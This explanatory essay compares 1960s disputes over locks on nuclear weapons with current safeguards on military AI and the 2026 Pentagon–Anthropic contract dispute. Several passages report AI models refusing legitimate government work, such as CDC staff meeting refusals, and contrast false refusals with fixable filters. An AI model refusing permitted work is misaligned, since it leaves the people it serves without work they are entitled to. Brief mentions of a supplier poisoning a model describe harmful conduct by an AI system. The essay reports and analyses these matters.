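# What nuclear weapon safety disputes teach about military AI safeguards that delay or refuse

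## What was the nuclear dispute, and which AI safeguards are compared with it?

From the late 1950s, weapons engineers and civilian officials in the United States pressed for locks and safety devices on nuclear weapons, but many military officers resisted. The officers worried that a device that could block unauthorised use of a weapon might also block its use when ordered. Armed forces now use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort intelligence, propose targets and steer weapons. Critics of the safeguards on these systems, including some in the Pentagon, raise much the same worry.

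The engineers wanted nuclear surety, meaning the safety, security and control measures that keep a nuclear weapon from detonating or being used without authority, while keeping it usable on a valid order. Safety measures guard against accidents such as fires and crashes, security measures against theft and seizure, and control measures against people who hold the weapon lawfully but have no order to fire it. William Stevens worked on these problems for about 30 years at Sandia, the laboratory responsible for much of the electrical side of US weapons. The National Security Archive (2022), a research group that gets government papers declassified, obtained and published his history of that work, which treats safety, security and control as one subject.

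Separate storage and slow assembly did much to safeguard early nuclear bombs. Crews kept the nuclear core apart from the rest of the bomb and inserted it only for a strike. The "sealed-pit" weapons of the late 1950s had the core built in, so the casing always contained everything required for a detonation, and switches, locks and rules had to provide the protection that separation once had. The weapons were also spreading. Sandia Corporation's *Nuclear Weapon Safety* (1961) lists bombs on airborne and ground alert, missiles on alert and air-defence weapons, some of them with allied forces, and notes that large numbers had to be ready within minutes of authorisation.

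### Always and never

The political scientist Peter Feaver, in *Guarding the Guardians* (1992), called the resulting problem the always/never dilemma. War on the Rocks summarises it as a requirement that the weapons always launch when a legitimate authority orders it and never launch otherwise. Scott Sagan concluded in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) that political leaders had asked the military to do the impossible. They wanted forces that could strike at any hour of any day, even after a catastrophic attack on the United States, but they also wanted no serious accident, accidental detonation or unauthorised use, ever (quoted in Milan, *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*).

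The demands that a weapon "always" work when ordered and "never" detonate otherwise do not conflict in every case. In January 1961, a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two four-megaton bombs. One went through most of its normal arming sequence as it fell, but a switch in the "safe" position prevented it from detonating. The switch made the bomb only slightly less likely to work when ordered.

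A safety device made the W47, the warhead of the Navy's Polaris missile, unreliable. The warhead's designers had not managed to make it "one-point safe", meaning that an accidental detonation at one spot in its explosive would produce no nuclear yield, and a moratorium on nuclear tests from 1958 to 1961 kept them from developing a version that was. Instead they put in a mechanical block, a wire of neutron-absorbing material that had to come out of the core before the warhead could work. Miller, Brown and Alonso (1987) report in *Report to Congress on Stockpile Reliability* that the mechanism corroded and, in many of the warheads that inspectors sampled, would not complete the arming operation. A large fraction of the W47s would have been duds, and the number was growing as the warheads aged. A new fission stage that needed no block fixed the problem. Miller and colleagues were arguing for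 continued nuclear testing, which gave them a reason to dwell on failures, but they were also reporting a fault in their own laboratory's design.

### The lock and the second person

A permissive action link (PAL) is a coded lock built into a nuclear weapon that prevents arming until someone enters the right code. The code is separate from the order to fire. In the present American system, according to War on the Rocks, the president uses different codes to prove his or her identity, and the PAL code only makes the warhead able to arm.

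Jerome Wiesner, President Kennedy's science adviser, described the first models in a memorandum of May 1962, attached to the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), in which Kennedy ordered locks for the weapons in NATO commands. Most bombs and longer-range missiles would get an electro-mechanical lock that had to receive a preset number. Where that would not fit, a combination lock would cover the socket for an arming plug. Wiesner listed four things such a lock might be for:

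- stopping a lone psychotic
- meeting the legal and political requirements of US control
- preventing unauthorised use by American or allied units in a crisis or in combat
- making a weapon useless to anyone who seized it

Each was technically harder than the one before, and he thought 1962 equipment could not fully achieve the last, because a captor might bypass the lock.

The two-person rule is older and cruder than the permissive action link (PAL). Sandia's report calls it the two-man rule, under which no single individual may have access to a weapon. Bombers later enforced a version of it with a second cockpit switch, mounted apart from the first, so that another crew member had to confirm the intent to release a bomb. The rule needs no outside message because a crew member depends on a colleague within reach, whereas a PAL can make the whole crew depend on a code held by someone else,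 perhaps a continent away. Most of what the officers disliked about PALs follows from this dependence on someone far away.

### What the officers objected to

General Lyman Lemnitzer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, presented the military's case to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1962), the congressional body that oversaw nuclear weapons. He accepted that locks were useful in certain areas but doubted their value for weapons wholly in American custody, which no foreign national could reach. The committee's chairman, Chet Holifield, whose inspection of NATO bases had helped start the programme, agreed with him about weapons on American ships.

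Locks can fail. Lemnitzer warned that a device "hurried through" development could leave the forces "disarmed, in effect". Wiesner answered that the equipment was simple and that people now generally agreed it would not reduce the weapons' inherent reliability. He may well have been right, but the W47's designers had been just as confident in their block, so his assurance is weaker evidence than test results would have been.

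A code can also get lost or arrive late. Lemnitzer expected communications in a nuclear war to be "tenuous", and Holifield's inspectors had found a base that relied on commercial and local telephone lines to reach the NATO commander in Paris. Wiesner conceded that a weapon would not work if its code never came, but he argued that a unit that could receive an order to fire could also receive the code.

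The way an unlock code reaches the crew can affect reliability much more than the lock itself. US Strategic Command, which runs the country's nuclear forces today, measures part of "always" as the probability that crews receive a valid order and do everything needed to commit a weapon, according to the Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (2026). In an invented example, an order gets through 90 per cent of the time, a code sent by a separate route follows it in 95 per cent of those cases, and the lock opens 999 times in 1,000. The crew can then fire in about 85 per cent of cases. If the code travels in the same message as the order, the figure is 89.9 per cent, about a tenth of a percentage point lower than with no lock.

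Wiesner's reply works wherever firing requires a new order, because the code can be sent with that order. It does not cover a commander who already has authority to fire if Washington is destroyed, and declassified documents confirm that presidents did delegate such authority. That commander would receive no message containing the code, so the lock would prevent him from using the authority he had been given.

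The officers' third fear was that an enemy could destroy whoever held the codes. Lemnitzer described American troops with intact weapons they could not use because a nuclear explosion had wiped out a headquarters. Sandia's engineers favoured coded switches, but they too cautioned in their report that central control might let an enemy disable a significant part of the force, by subversion as well as by attack. Wiesner pointed out that any level of command could hold the code, and that in an emergency the custodial officer in the field could have it. That would make the weapon as ready as an unlocked one, but it would give up much of the control. A code kept with the unit would survive the loss of Washington but stop little beyond a lone intruder. Keeping it in Washington would also guard against a rebellious colonel, but the code could be lost if Washington were destroyed.

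The dispute was also about trust. When Sandia staff presented a device that kept a weapon from arming until it sensed the conditions of real delivery, they called it a "goofproofer", and Air Force officers told them bluntly that the service had no "goof off" personnel. The name of the lock was also contentious, and changed from "prescribed" action link to "permissive" action link, which sounded less restrictive. Wounded pride may explain part of this reaction, but there was also a practical reason to object. Armed forces give commanders discretion because plans fail and headquarters can lose contact. A lock removes that discretion in exactly those conditions, and removes it from every officer because a few might abuse it.

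All four objections rested on a general rule, which the Joint Chiefs stated outright: no single device could be expected to increase both safety and readiness. Sandia disputed this in its report. It granted that the easy way to make a weapon safer is to make it less ready, but thought careful design could often make the loss of readiness negligible. A safer weapon might even be allowed to stand at higher readiness than anyone would otherwise tolerate. A later case supports Sandia's view. In 1990, after years of doubt about the safety of one type of nuclear missile, the defence secretary, Richard Cheney, banned it from alert bombers in peacetime, so the lack of a safety feature left the force less ready.

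### Three safeguards on military AI

"Military AI" covers many kinds of system. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) distinguish software that supports decisions, by processing intelligence or nominating targets, from AI inside weapons and from AI for logistics and office work. They warn that a criticism of one type of system does not always apply to another. The same is true of safeguards, because their drawbacks differ.

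| Safeguard | What it is | Where it mostly occurs | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approval step | A point at which a system must wait for a person's consent before it acts | Target-selection software; weapons with a link to an operator | Time |
| Refusal | A model's declining to do what it was asked because it judges the request unsafe or forbidden | Language models used for planning and intelligence | Availability |
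| Restricted autonomy | Limits set in advance on the targets, places, times or actions a system may choose without a person | Autonomous weapons, singly or in swarms | Scope |

In one example, software searches drone video and proposes a vehicle as a target, and an officer decides whether to consent. The approval step's latency is the time it adds between detecting something and acting on it. If the officer is at the far end of a radio link, jamming can turn that delay into a complete block, which is the same problem Lemnitzer had. A different risk is that the officer defers to the machine and always says yes, which adds delay without adding judgement. Wood and colleagues list this habit, called automation bias, among the common objections to decision-support software.

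Refusal is a behaviour of language models, which answer written requests with text. An analyst might ask one to summarise intercepted messages about explosives and get a reply that it cannot help. If the work was legitimate, that is a false refusal. The model will still answer the next question, so less is lost than when a warhead fails to detonate, but the loss is harder to foresee. Image-recognition software that scores vehicles can be wrong, but it does not refuse.

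Under restricted autonomy, a commander sets limits before the mission on what a weapon may do. For example, the commander might allow it to attack radar transmitters inside a marked area for half an hour. The weapon can then act at machine speed without waiting for human approval, but it does nothing outside those limits, even if a real target is just beyond them. This matters most for what Wood and colleagues call "last mile targeting", where AI guides a weapon that has lost its connection to a human operator. Since nobody can approve an attack at that point, any remaining restraint has to come from the limits already set.

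### How a language model comes to refuse

Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing. At that stage, the model has no consistent tendency to refuse requests. Developers then train it further on examples and ratings of good replies, rewarding refusals for some requests. This changes the model weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and produces a tendency to refuse that has no exact boundaries. Nobody can inspect the model and read off a list of forbidden topics, and a request that fails in one wording may succeed in another.

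Many developers add separate filters, smaller programs that read the request or the draft answer and block it if it looks dangerous. A blocked answer and a trained refusal can look alike to the user, but an operator can loosen or remove a filter without changing the model's weights, while changing a trained refusal usually requires more training.

A usage policy, by contrast, is a set of contract terms in which a company forbids certain uses of its model. It binds the customer but does not change the software, so a model may do what the contract forbids or refuse what the contract allows. A false refusal is a technical fault to be fixed, whereas an officer whose intended use breaks the policy has a legal and political dispute with the supplier. Public debate often confuses these two problems.

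### When a nuclear lesson carries over

A lesson from the nuclear dispute applies to an AI safeguard only if the cause behind it is also present in the AI case. Two safeguards can have similar effects for different reasons, as may be true of an approval step and a PAL, which both make someone wait, or a refusal and a locked warhead, which both leave an officer without what they need. For instance, people feared that unlock codes would arrive too late because the weapons needed a message from a distant holder. A drone that needs consent over a jammed radio link has the same dependence, so the nuclear experience applies directly. A language model running on a computer in the user's tent doesn't have this dependence. It refuses because of how its training or filters sort requests, so better communications would not prevent its refusals.

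At least one cause has no nuclear counterpart. According to an essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point, mostly about AI far more capable than today's, nuclear security comes down to controlling people, through locks, treaties and chains of command, whereas AI safety also means controlling the system itself. The designers of the PAL had to consider psychotics, mutineers and thieves, but not whether the bomb would misread its instructions.

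## How was the nuclear dispute settled, and what did the settlement leave open?

President Kennedy settled the argument over locks in June 1962, but only for weapons in Europe. Coded controls took about 15 more years to reach the bombers and land-based missiles in the United States, and longer to reach missile submarines. Britain never fitted them to its own weapons. Engineers and planners addressed much of the officers' objection by changing when and how a crew got its code.

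### From a RAND memorandum to a presidential order

The proposal to put a lock on the weapon itself dates from at least 15 October 1958. Fred Iklé, an analyst at RAND, a think tank that then worked for the Air Force, called for such locks in *On the Risk of an Accidental or Unauthorized Nuclear Detonation* (Iklé, 1958). He also called for more sensors to keep a warhead from firing outside the conditions of real use. He later explained, in a recollection quoted in Isegoria's blog post *Nuclear Explosion*, that a single airman sometimes had access to a weapon and that a madman cannot be deterred.

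Stevens (2001), in *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories*, credits Iklé's memorandum with drawing national attention to the risk and helping to establish the screening of people in sensitive nuclear jobs. Unlike screening, a lock changed the weapon itself, and it took a political problem in Europe to get one adopted.

Sandia's engineers had meanwhile built most of a lock for another purpose. A missile warhead can stay unarmed until a sensor detects the acceleration of launch, but that doesn't work for a demolition charge, which sits still until it explodes. Don Wilkes of Sandia therefore invented a switch that closed when it received a particular series of electrical pulses from outside the weapon. In 1960 two of his colleagues described it in a routine briefing to Harold Agnew, who led the weapons division at Los Alamos.

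That December, Agnew went to Europe as scientific adviser to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. The details are hazy, but in the usual account the visitors found a German aircraft on a runway with a German pilot in the cockpit and usable American nuclear weapons aboard. The only American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. When asked what he would do if the pilot took off without permission, the sentry said he would shoot the pilot. Agnew told him to shoot the bomb instead. Back home, Agnew saw that the coded switch could replace the sentry as the means of preventing use of the weapons without American permission.

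The new administration soon issued a presidential memorandum on protecting nuclear weapons in NATO Europe against unauthorised use, dated 6 April 1961 in the Federation of American Scientists' *NSAM List*. Three high-level committees studied the hardware between spring 1961 and the following winter, but they did not reach a consensus. According to Stevens, some of the studies recommended no lock at all because their members thought guards were enough.

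Jerome Wiesner's memorandum of 29 May 1962 gave Kennedy five options for fitting locks to nuclear weapons, all feasible on a crash schedule. The narrowest covered the Jupiter missiles in Turkey and Italy and the bombs on allied aircraft standing alert, for about $2.9 million by June 1963. The widest covered every weapon committed to NATO, including those in American hands and those for carrier aircraft in European waters, for about $23.4 million by August 1964. Wiesner wrote that since the cost was small either way, the president could decide "solely in terms of broad policy considerations". On 6 June Kennedy chose the widest option in a White House order, NSAM 160, overruling General Lemnitzer's argument that weapons in purely American custody did not need locks.

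### The slow spread

Four months after the order, during the Cuban missile crisis, the Jupiters in Turkey still had no locks, and the Joint Chiefs told the American commander there to destroy the missiles rather than let anyone launch them without the president's permission. In March 1963 officials gave the lock programme the highest national priority, as the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) records. Wiesner's plan had left out the Davy Crockett, a very small missile for front-line troops, because the available hardware did not suit it.

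The programme moved slowly outside Europe. An August 1963 Department of Defense memorandum, *Permissive link for Minuteman*, put off any decision on locks for the Minuteman, the main American land-based intercontinental missile, until a feasibility report was ready. Kennedy's order had also called for research on better locks. Stevens recounts that Sandia finished developing a more tamper-resistant system by mid-1965, then shelved it to wait for a customer.

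Work resumed after another scare in 1974, when an armed conflict broke out between two NATO members, presumably Greece and Turkey. The defence secretary learned that many of the shorter-range weapons in the region still had no PAL, ten years after the completion date in Wiesner's plan. Fitting the remaining locks took two more years, and strategic bombers and Minuteman missiles got coded controls at about the same time. In 1981, roughly half of the American nuclear weapons in Europe still relied on mechanical combination locks, a type Wiesner had proposed as a stopgap.

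### How design reduced the conflict

The most important change was to unlock the PAL early. Stevens explains why by comparing it with a safety switch, which also interrupts the arming circuit. A safety switch should close as late as possible, once the crew has irrevocably committed the weapon to its target. But a PAL should be unlocked as soon as practicable after a valid authorisation, so that the crew spends no time on it in the last minutes before firing.

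With the first coded locks on missiles, headquarters authorised use and sent the crew the code. A crew member plugged a portable controller into the weapon on the ground and entered the code, a short number. This closed a switch, which left the weapon as ready as one without a lock. Later locks for bombs let the aircrew enter the code from the cockpit.

Unlocking a weapon early removes the lock's protection, so the designers of the B-1 bomber added a second barrier. Ground crews unlocked the PALs before an alert aircraft took off, but a separate coded switch prevented the aircrew from releasing the bombs until they received an authorisation code. Other forces have less protection at this stage. According to War on the Rocks, American controls concentrate on the time before the president authorises any use, and the danger of an unauthorised launch grows after a first limited strike, when leaders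 most need control.

A second change was to send the unlock code in the same message as the launch order, as has been done for Minuteman crews since 1977. Blair (2015), a former Minuteman launch officer, compares the length of the whole message to a tweet. Some later warheads accept several codes, so headquarters can unlock one group of weapons with a single transmission and leave the rest locked.

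These measures don't help if an enemy destroys the headquarters that holds the codes. The planners therefore chose to keep copies in several places, though not with the commanders of individual weapons. This increased the number of people who could misuse the codes, but the planners accepted that risk because they gave the survival of the force high priority. The officers lost the argument about having locks, but their fear of a decapitating strike still shaped the system.

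Rehearsal addressed the fear that the equipment would fail. Some PALs accept a training code, which produces a realistic response without unlocking anything. The Nautilus Institute describes simulated electronic launches of Minuteman missiles twice a year, and tests that run from the transmission of a message to the release of a weapon. Crews also replace the Minuteman codes every year. Malmstrom Air Force Base's *A report from the alert force* calls this the most challenging of the annual peacetime operations, with weeks of planning and hundreds of specialists, and reports that the force stayed at its required alert level throughout. The peacetime burden of the controls is therefore mostly labour. But according to the Nautilus Institute, the military does not combine the probability that crews carry out an order with the probability that the weapon then works, so nobody outside the military,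 at least, can calculate the reliability of the whole process.

Rehearsal can also create danger. Launch exercises for the Pershing II, an Army missile of the 1980s, ran a computerised countdown that stopped one second before take-off. The National Security Archive recounts that Stevens feared somebody could turn such an exercise into a real launch, and formally dissented from the Army's plan. An Army captain who had worked at Sandia found a way to make realistic practice safer, by adding a further lock to the missile's first stage that needed a coded signal.

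Designers were less successful at reconciling the two goals when handling wrong codes. A lock with a short code needs a limit on guesses, but a tired crew can use up those guesses by mistake. Stein and Feaver report in *Assuring Control of Nuclear Weapons* (1987) that on the more advanced models, too many false codes leave the weapon inoperative until it goes back to the factory, so it can be recovered but not in time for the war. Designers reduced the risk of a crew locking its own weapon by letting crews check a code in advance and practise with training codes, but they could not remove that risk without giving a thief unlimited attempts.

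The laboratories also hired and assigned people to attack the locks. Specialists at the National Security Agency, the government's code-breaking service, spent about two weeks trying to pick the first electromechanical model, which was noisy, and failed. John Kane, who worked in the same Sandia division as the lock's inventor, was not satisfied and eventually found a way to pick it. Sandia later set up a separate team for such attacks. Kane's success suggests that a tester's knowledge of the technology may matter more than their distance from the designers' organisation, a point Stevens also makes.

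### Who decided, who paid and what the services got

The locks' design made them tolerable, but the services still did not volunteer to buy them. In the late 1950s, the services had at first declined to fund a much smaller expense, the installation of a bomber control panel that Sandia had redesigned because the existing one made it too easy to arm a bomb by mistake. Stevens presents that standoff as an early example of the different priorities of safety advocates and those responsible for operations.

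Kennedy avoided a repeat in two ways. He issued the order himself, with authority over all the services. He also asked Congress for a supplementary appropriation for the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that built the warheads, so no general had to give up aircraft or missiles to pay for locks.

The services also benefited from accepting the locks, because commanders could disperse locked weapons in a crisis without giving up control of them. Dispersal made the weapons harder to destroy in one attack.

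Resentment remained, and some of it was justified, because the batteries and chargers for the early PALs were unreliable. Two Sandia engineers, Gene Ives and Ken Flynn, went to Europe, where they helped soldiers fix faults in the equipment and procedures, sent design changes back to the laboratory and calmed some of the anger. Two of their colleagues had earlier worked with American officers there to devise the system for managing and releasing the codes. The users therefore helped decide how the lock would work, although they could not refuse to have one.

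It is hard to tell which of these mattered most, since Europe got them all at once. The long delay elsewhere at least suggests that a good design was not enough. Sandia had a better lock available in 1965, but for years nobody with authority over the other forces insisted on using it.

### Submarines and the British

The US Navy did not put PALs on its submarine missiles until the 1990s. It had a better case than most for leaving them off, because no foreign troops had custody of the missiles, they were hard to steal, and a submerged submarine may receive messages late or only a few characters at a time. The Navy relied on people instead. A launch required several keys, announcements over the boat's loudspeakers and the participation of most of the crew.

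The Navy supported physical controls on some weapons. On surface ships, it had insisted that a local commander hold a removable part of some nuclear weapons until the decision to fire. Stevens reports that the same arrangement was "intolerable" for submarine missiles because it would have reduced readiness.

Relying on the crew had a weakness that the procedures did not reveal. A review of the Polaris A-3 missile found that a knowledgeable sailor could make a missile launch under power by tampering with the shielding around certain circuits. Officials rejected the Navy's first remedy as inadequate and required fleet-wide changes that cost millions of dollars. The Navy did not begin adding a coded control to its missile submarines until the late 1990s.

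Britain never adopted PALs for its own weapons. The BBC programme Newsnight reported in 2007 that the government's chief scientific adviser had recommended them in the 1960s, and that the Royal Navy had objected to the suggestion that its senior officers might defy clear orders. The Royal Air Force armed its bombs with a simple key, like a bicycle lock key, until it withdrew them in 1998. American officers had taken similar offence at Sandia's "goofproofers" and been overruled, but no British leader overruled the Navy.

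### Did the Minuteman code consist of zeros?

A government can also install a lock that gives no protection in practice. *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark* (Blair, 2004) alleges that this happened with the Minuteman missiles. Robert McNamara, defence secretary under Kennedy and Johnson, believed he had made sure the missiles had locks. Bruce Blair told him that the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the Air Force's nuclear bombers and missiles, had set the combination to eight zeros and that every crew knew it. McNamara replied that he was "shocked, absolutely shocked and outraged". By Blair's account, SAC worried less about an unauthorised launch than about a lock interfering with a wartime order.

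The device was a panel in the underground control centre. A missile would not launch on command unless the crew had first used the panel to "enable" it. The panel was meant to serve much the same purpose as a PAL, though it was not strictly one, since it did not lock the warhead itself.

When the House Armed Services Committee asked about the story, the Air Force replied that nobody had ever used eight zeros to enable a Minuteman missile, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (January 2014). The denial rests on a description of the procedure, quoted in Commonplace Facts (2020), in which a crew must first enable the missile and two separate control centres must then command it to launch, with codes that are not stored in the centres.

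According to Jacobson (2018), in *Q&A*, Blair served as a Minuteman launch officer from 1972 to 1974, so he could draw on his own memory. In his 2015 reply to the Air Force, he added documents. A technical manual in force in June 1973 gives eight zeros as the panel's setting "under normal conditions". That alone could mean only that the panel was set to zeros when not in use, but the launch checklist in the same manual includes a step for turning the enabling switch and none for entering a code. The checklist of March 1978 does include a step for entering a code.

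The best evidence is SAC's own history for 1977, which Blair quotes. It describes a programme called Rivet Save, which was to end each launch control centre's (LCC's) independent ability to launch "by removing the launch enable code from the LCC". A new panel would work only with a code that arrived in the launch order. So until 1977 the code was in the room with the crew, whatever its digits were. The procedure the Air Force described to Congress appears to be the one SAC introduced that year.

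Blair is probably right that the panel was no obstacle to a crew that wanted to launch without orders. Other parts of his story have weaker support. The manuals give no reason for SAC's choice of zeros, the claim that McNamara did not know about them rests on Blair's report of a conversation, and Blair served for only part of the period. Even with the zeros, a launch was not easy for one person, because both crew members had to turn their keys together. But that protection depended on both being awake, and Blair says that crews had long slept on duty in violation of the two-person rule.

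Those naps help explain the change. SAC wanted to save money by using fewer crews, who would have to serve more often, so it decided to let one officer sleep during a shift. It then needed a technical barrier to make up for having only one officer awake. The SAC history thus points to staffing as the reason the locks came into use in 1977. Blair's 2004 article leaves the impression that his warnings about terrorists were the reason, because it mentions them just before noting the locks' introduction. Like the commanders in Europe, SAC accepted a working lock when it got something it wanted in return, which in this case was lower staffing costs.

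Stevens describes a more open case of the same problem. The B61-5 was the first bomb with an improved safety system, which kept the bomb from arming without a special electrical signal. The ageing F-4 fighters that carried it on alert in Europe could not send that signal in flight. Stevens argued that the loading crew should send it on the ground when they entered the PAL code. The Air Force instead used a bypass switch on the bomb, so the aircraft stood on alert in peacetime with one of the bomb's two main safety features disabled. An inspection that checked only whether the bomb had the feature would have missed this.

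### Five lessons to test on AI

The nuclear record suggests five lessons, each of which could turn out to be false for AI safeguards.

1. A safeguard costs little readiness if people can satisfy it before the urgent moment. For AI, the test is whether a commander can give consent or set limits in advance and still prevent the errors and misuse that the safeguard is for.
2. A safeguard blocks fewer valid orders if it needs no message beyond the order itself. Evaluators could compare how many valid orders a unit completes with and without the safeguard while its communications are jammed. If the failures are just as common with good communications, the lesson does not apply.
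3. Users have grounds to trust a safeguard once they have rehearsed the whole sequence with it switched on and skilled people have tried to defeat it. This holds for AI only if the delays and false refusals in exercises are a good guide to those in real operations.
4. Armed forces adopt a safeguard when someone above them orders it, the money does not come out of their own budget and they gain some freedom in return. Units that bought and kept AI safeguards without any of these would count against it.
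5. Users who value readiness more than a safeguard will tend to switch it off or make it trivial unless an outsider inspects it. The test is to compare the settings on systems in the field, including how often people approve without looking, with what the official policy requires.

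## What is the readiness objection to AI safeguards, and how far does it repeat the nuclear one?

President Kennedy overruled General Lemnitzer and the other generals who made the readiness objection in 1962, but in 2026 the people making it run the Pentagon. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, made it in *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, a memorandum issued on 9 January 2026 by the Department of War, the administration's name for the Department of Defense. In June President Trump directed the armed forces and national security agencies to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). Nobody in the executive branch is therefore placed to overrule the objectors as Kennedy did, and the best-known resistance has come from a supplier, the AI company Anthropic.

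### What the January memo orders

Hegseth describes military AI as a race in which "speed wins". He writes that officials must accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of ...". Alignment means how well a system's behaviour matches what people intend. A model is imperfectly aligned if it refuses a lawful request or proposes the wrong building as a target. Hegseth treats both kinds of error as a smaller risk than going without the system, but he does not estimate either risk.

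The memo tells officials to eliminate "blockers" in areas including data sharing, hiring, and "test and evaluation and certification". This could mean that tests are the blockers or that something is blocking the tests. Hegseth used nearly the same list in a speech that month and called the barriers "operational risks". Lopez's official account of the speech, *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, describes the targets as people whose work is meant to create barriers, which fits testers better than people who obstruct tests.

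A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive any requirement that is not in statute. The Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons are departmental policy, so the board could in principle waive them, although Hegseth does not mention these rules or human approval of attacks. One of his seven priority projects is to build AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) for work "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to attacking it.

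Hegseth addresses usage policies more directly. He wants models free of any supplier's terms "that may limit lawful military applications", and he gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" wording into every AI contract. That wording does not change the refusals trained into a model.

The department has exempted at least one approval step from this argument. In February a senior defence official confirmed that a human remains "in the loop" on every decision to use nuclear weapons, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon's showdown with Anthropic* (2026).

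### A refusal in mid-operation

Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, took charge of the Pentagon's AI work in August 2025 and started by reading the contracts. Anthropic's language model, Claude, was then one of the few available on classified networks. Michael says its terms forbade officers from even planning a "kinetic strike", meaning an attack with physical force, and he set out to renegotiate them.

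Michael's fear of a refusal dates from January 2026, when American forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. An Anthropic executive afterwards asked Palantir, the contractor that supplies Claude to the Pentagon, whether the raid had used the model, and Palantir told Michael. In the All-In podcast episode *Inside the Iran War and the Pentagon's Feud with Anthropic* (2026), he recalled wondering "what if this software went down, some guardrail kicked up, some refusal happened" in the next such fight, with people at risk. Anthropic denies that it expressed concern about the raid and told reporters that it had discussed only routine technical matters with its partners.

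Michael's question covers several different failures. A server failure can take the software down, a filter can block an answer, or the model can refuse because of its training. He also feared that the company might cut off service, or that a rogue developer might "poison" the model so that it misled its users. Michael told the podcast's hosts that he wanted several suppliers on identical terms, as Ma (2026) also reports in *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'*. More suppliers would help with an outage or a cut-off, but a second supplier helps with a refusal only if its model would answer the request that the first one declined.

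Some of these failures are less likely than Michael suggested. He said on the podcast that Anthropic held the controls for the model and could change it. But in a lawsuit over the Pentagon's later decision to label the company a supply-chain risk, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records as undisputed that Anthropic had no back door into the deployed system. Anthropic could not enforce its military usage policy by technical means or see directly how the department used the model. Claude Gov, the version for national security users, had a monitor that only recorded risk scores and could not block anything.

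Trained refusals remain possible. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), a ruling in a parallel case, the majority noted that built-in restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. Staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention met refusals in 2025 while using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to resolve the problem. These refusals are good evidence that a model can obstruct legitimate government work. They are weaker evidence about a raid, because officers would be using a model adapted for them. Michael was also describing something he feared rather than something that had happened.

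### Ninety seconds

Michael also argues that a human could not react quickly enough to some missile attacks. He imagines a Chinese hypersonic missile, which flies at more than five times the speed of sound, and a defender with 90 seconds "before it separates" and surrounds its payload with decoys. A human might not be able to tell the payload from the decoys, he argues. The Pentagon hopes to hit such missiles from orbit with Golden Dome, a planned missile shield. Michael considers automation low-risk here because the interception happens in space, against something already attacking.

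Press accounts such as SecurityWeek's *Pentagon's Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic* reduced this to 90 seconds to respond, which readers could take for the time until impact. In Michael's fuller version, the 90 seconds end when the target becomes harder to identify. He also said that a shield needs a layer of defences on the ground, so a missed window would make interception less likely but still possible.

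The example is a strong argument against asking a person to approve each shot, but it has less to do with refusals. Telling a warhead from a decoy requires software that reads sensor data, and it is unclear what a language model such as Claude would add.

Michael put a version of the case to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the two sides disagree about how he replied. Albergotti (2026), in *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*, dates the exchange to early December 2025. People familiar with the administration told him that Amodei had said the Pentagon should check with Anthropic during the attack. A company spokesman called this "patently false" and said that every contract draft Anthropic proposed would have allowed missile defence. A defence official gave The Philadelphia Inquirer a different account, in which the meeting took place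 in January, the example was an intercontinental ballistic missile, and Amodei replied that the Pentagon could call and they would work it out. Michael told Pirate Wires (2026), an online publication, that 20 people in the room could confirm his account.

The disagreement is narrower in Michael's own account. On the podcast he said that Anthropic offered an exception for the hypersonic missile, then one for a drone swarm, and that Amodei said "just call me if you need another exception". If that is accurate, an officer could have shot down a missile without phoning anyone, and a call would have been needed only for uses not yet listed. But Michael remembered a vaguer offer when he spoke to Pirate Wires ("maybe that's an exception"). The draft contract language that he and Amodei emailed each other from December to March is better evidence of what Anthropic offered than anyone's memory of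 a meeting.

Michael's main objection was to having to ask for exceptions at all. He said he could not predict every use of AI for the next 20 years and did not want to ask a company's permission in a crisis. How serious this problem is depends on how much the contract forbids. The older terms he described prohibited a long list of activities, so officers would have needed exceptions constantly. By early 2026 Anthropic was insisting on only two prohibitions, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, so most military work needed no exception. Even a short list of prohibitions can be unclear, though. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, points out that people do not agree on what "autonomous weapons" means, and an officer with a new kind of drone might not know whether the prohibition covered it.

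### The request for "minimal refusal rates"

The Pentagon has also tried to reduce refusals through a contract. The evidence came from a freedom-of-information lawsuit and appears in The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026). OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had a prototype agreement with the department worth up to $200 million. Under a document labelled as an updated version of that agreement, the company was to test and refine "OpenAI Mission Models", defined as national security models with "minimal refusal rates".

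Accounts differ on whether the clause was ever in force. A separate paper shows both parties agreeing on 6 February to a version with the same number. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed contract, withdrew the confirmation hours later, and eventually said it was not the final version. OpenAI says it never agreed to the wording, which it describes as an early proposal that it rejected and the department removed. The Pentagon's spokesman said the phrase is not in any "active" contract, a narrower denial than OpenAI's. The version signed on 27 February has the same heading, but the department blacked out all the text beneath it.

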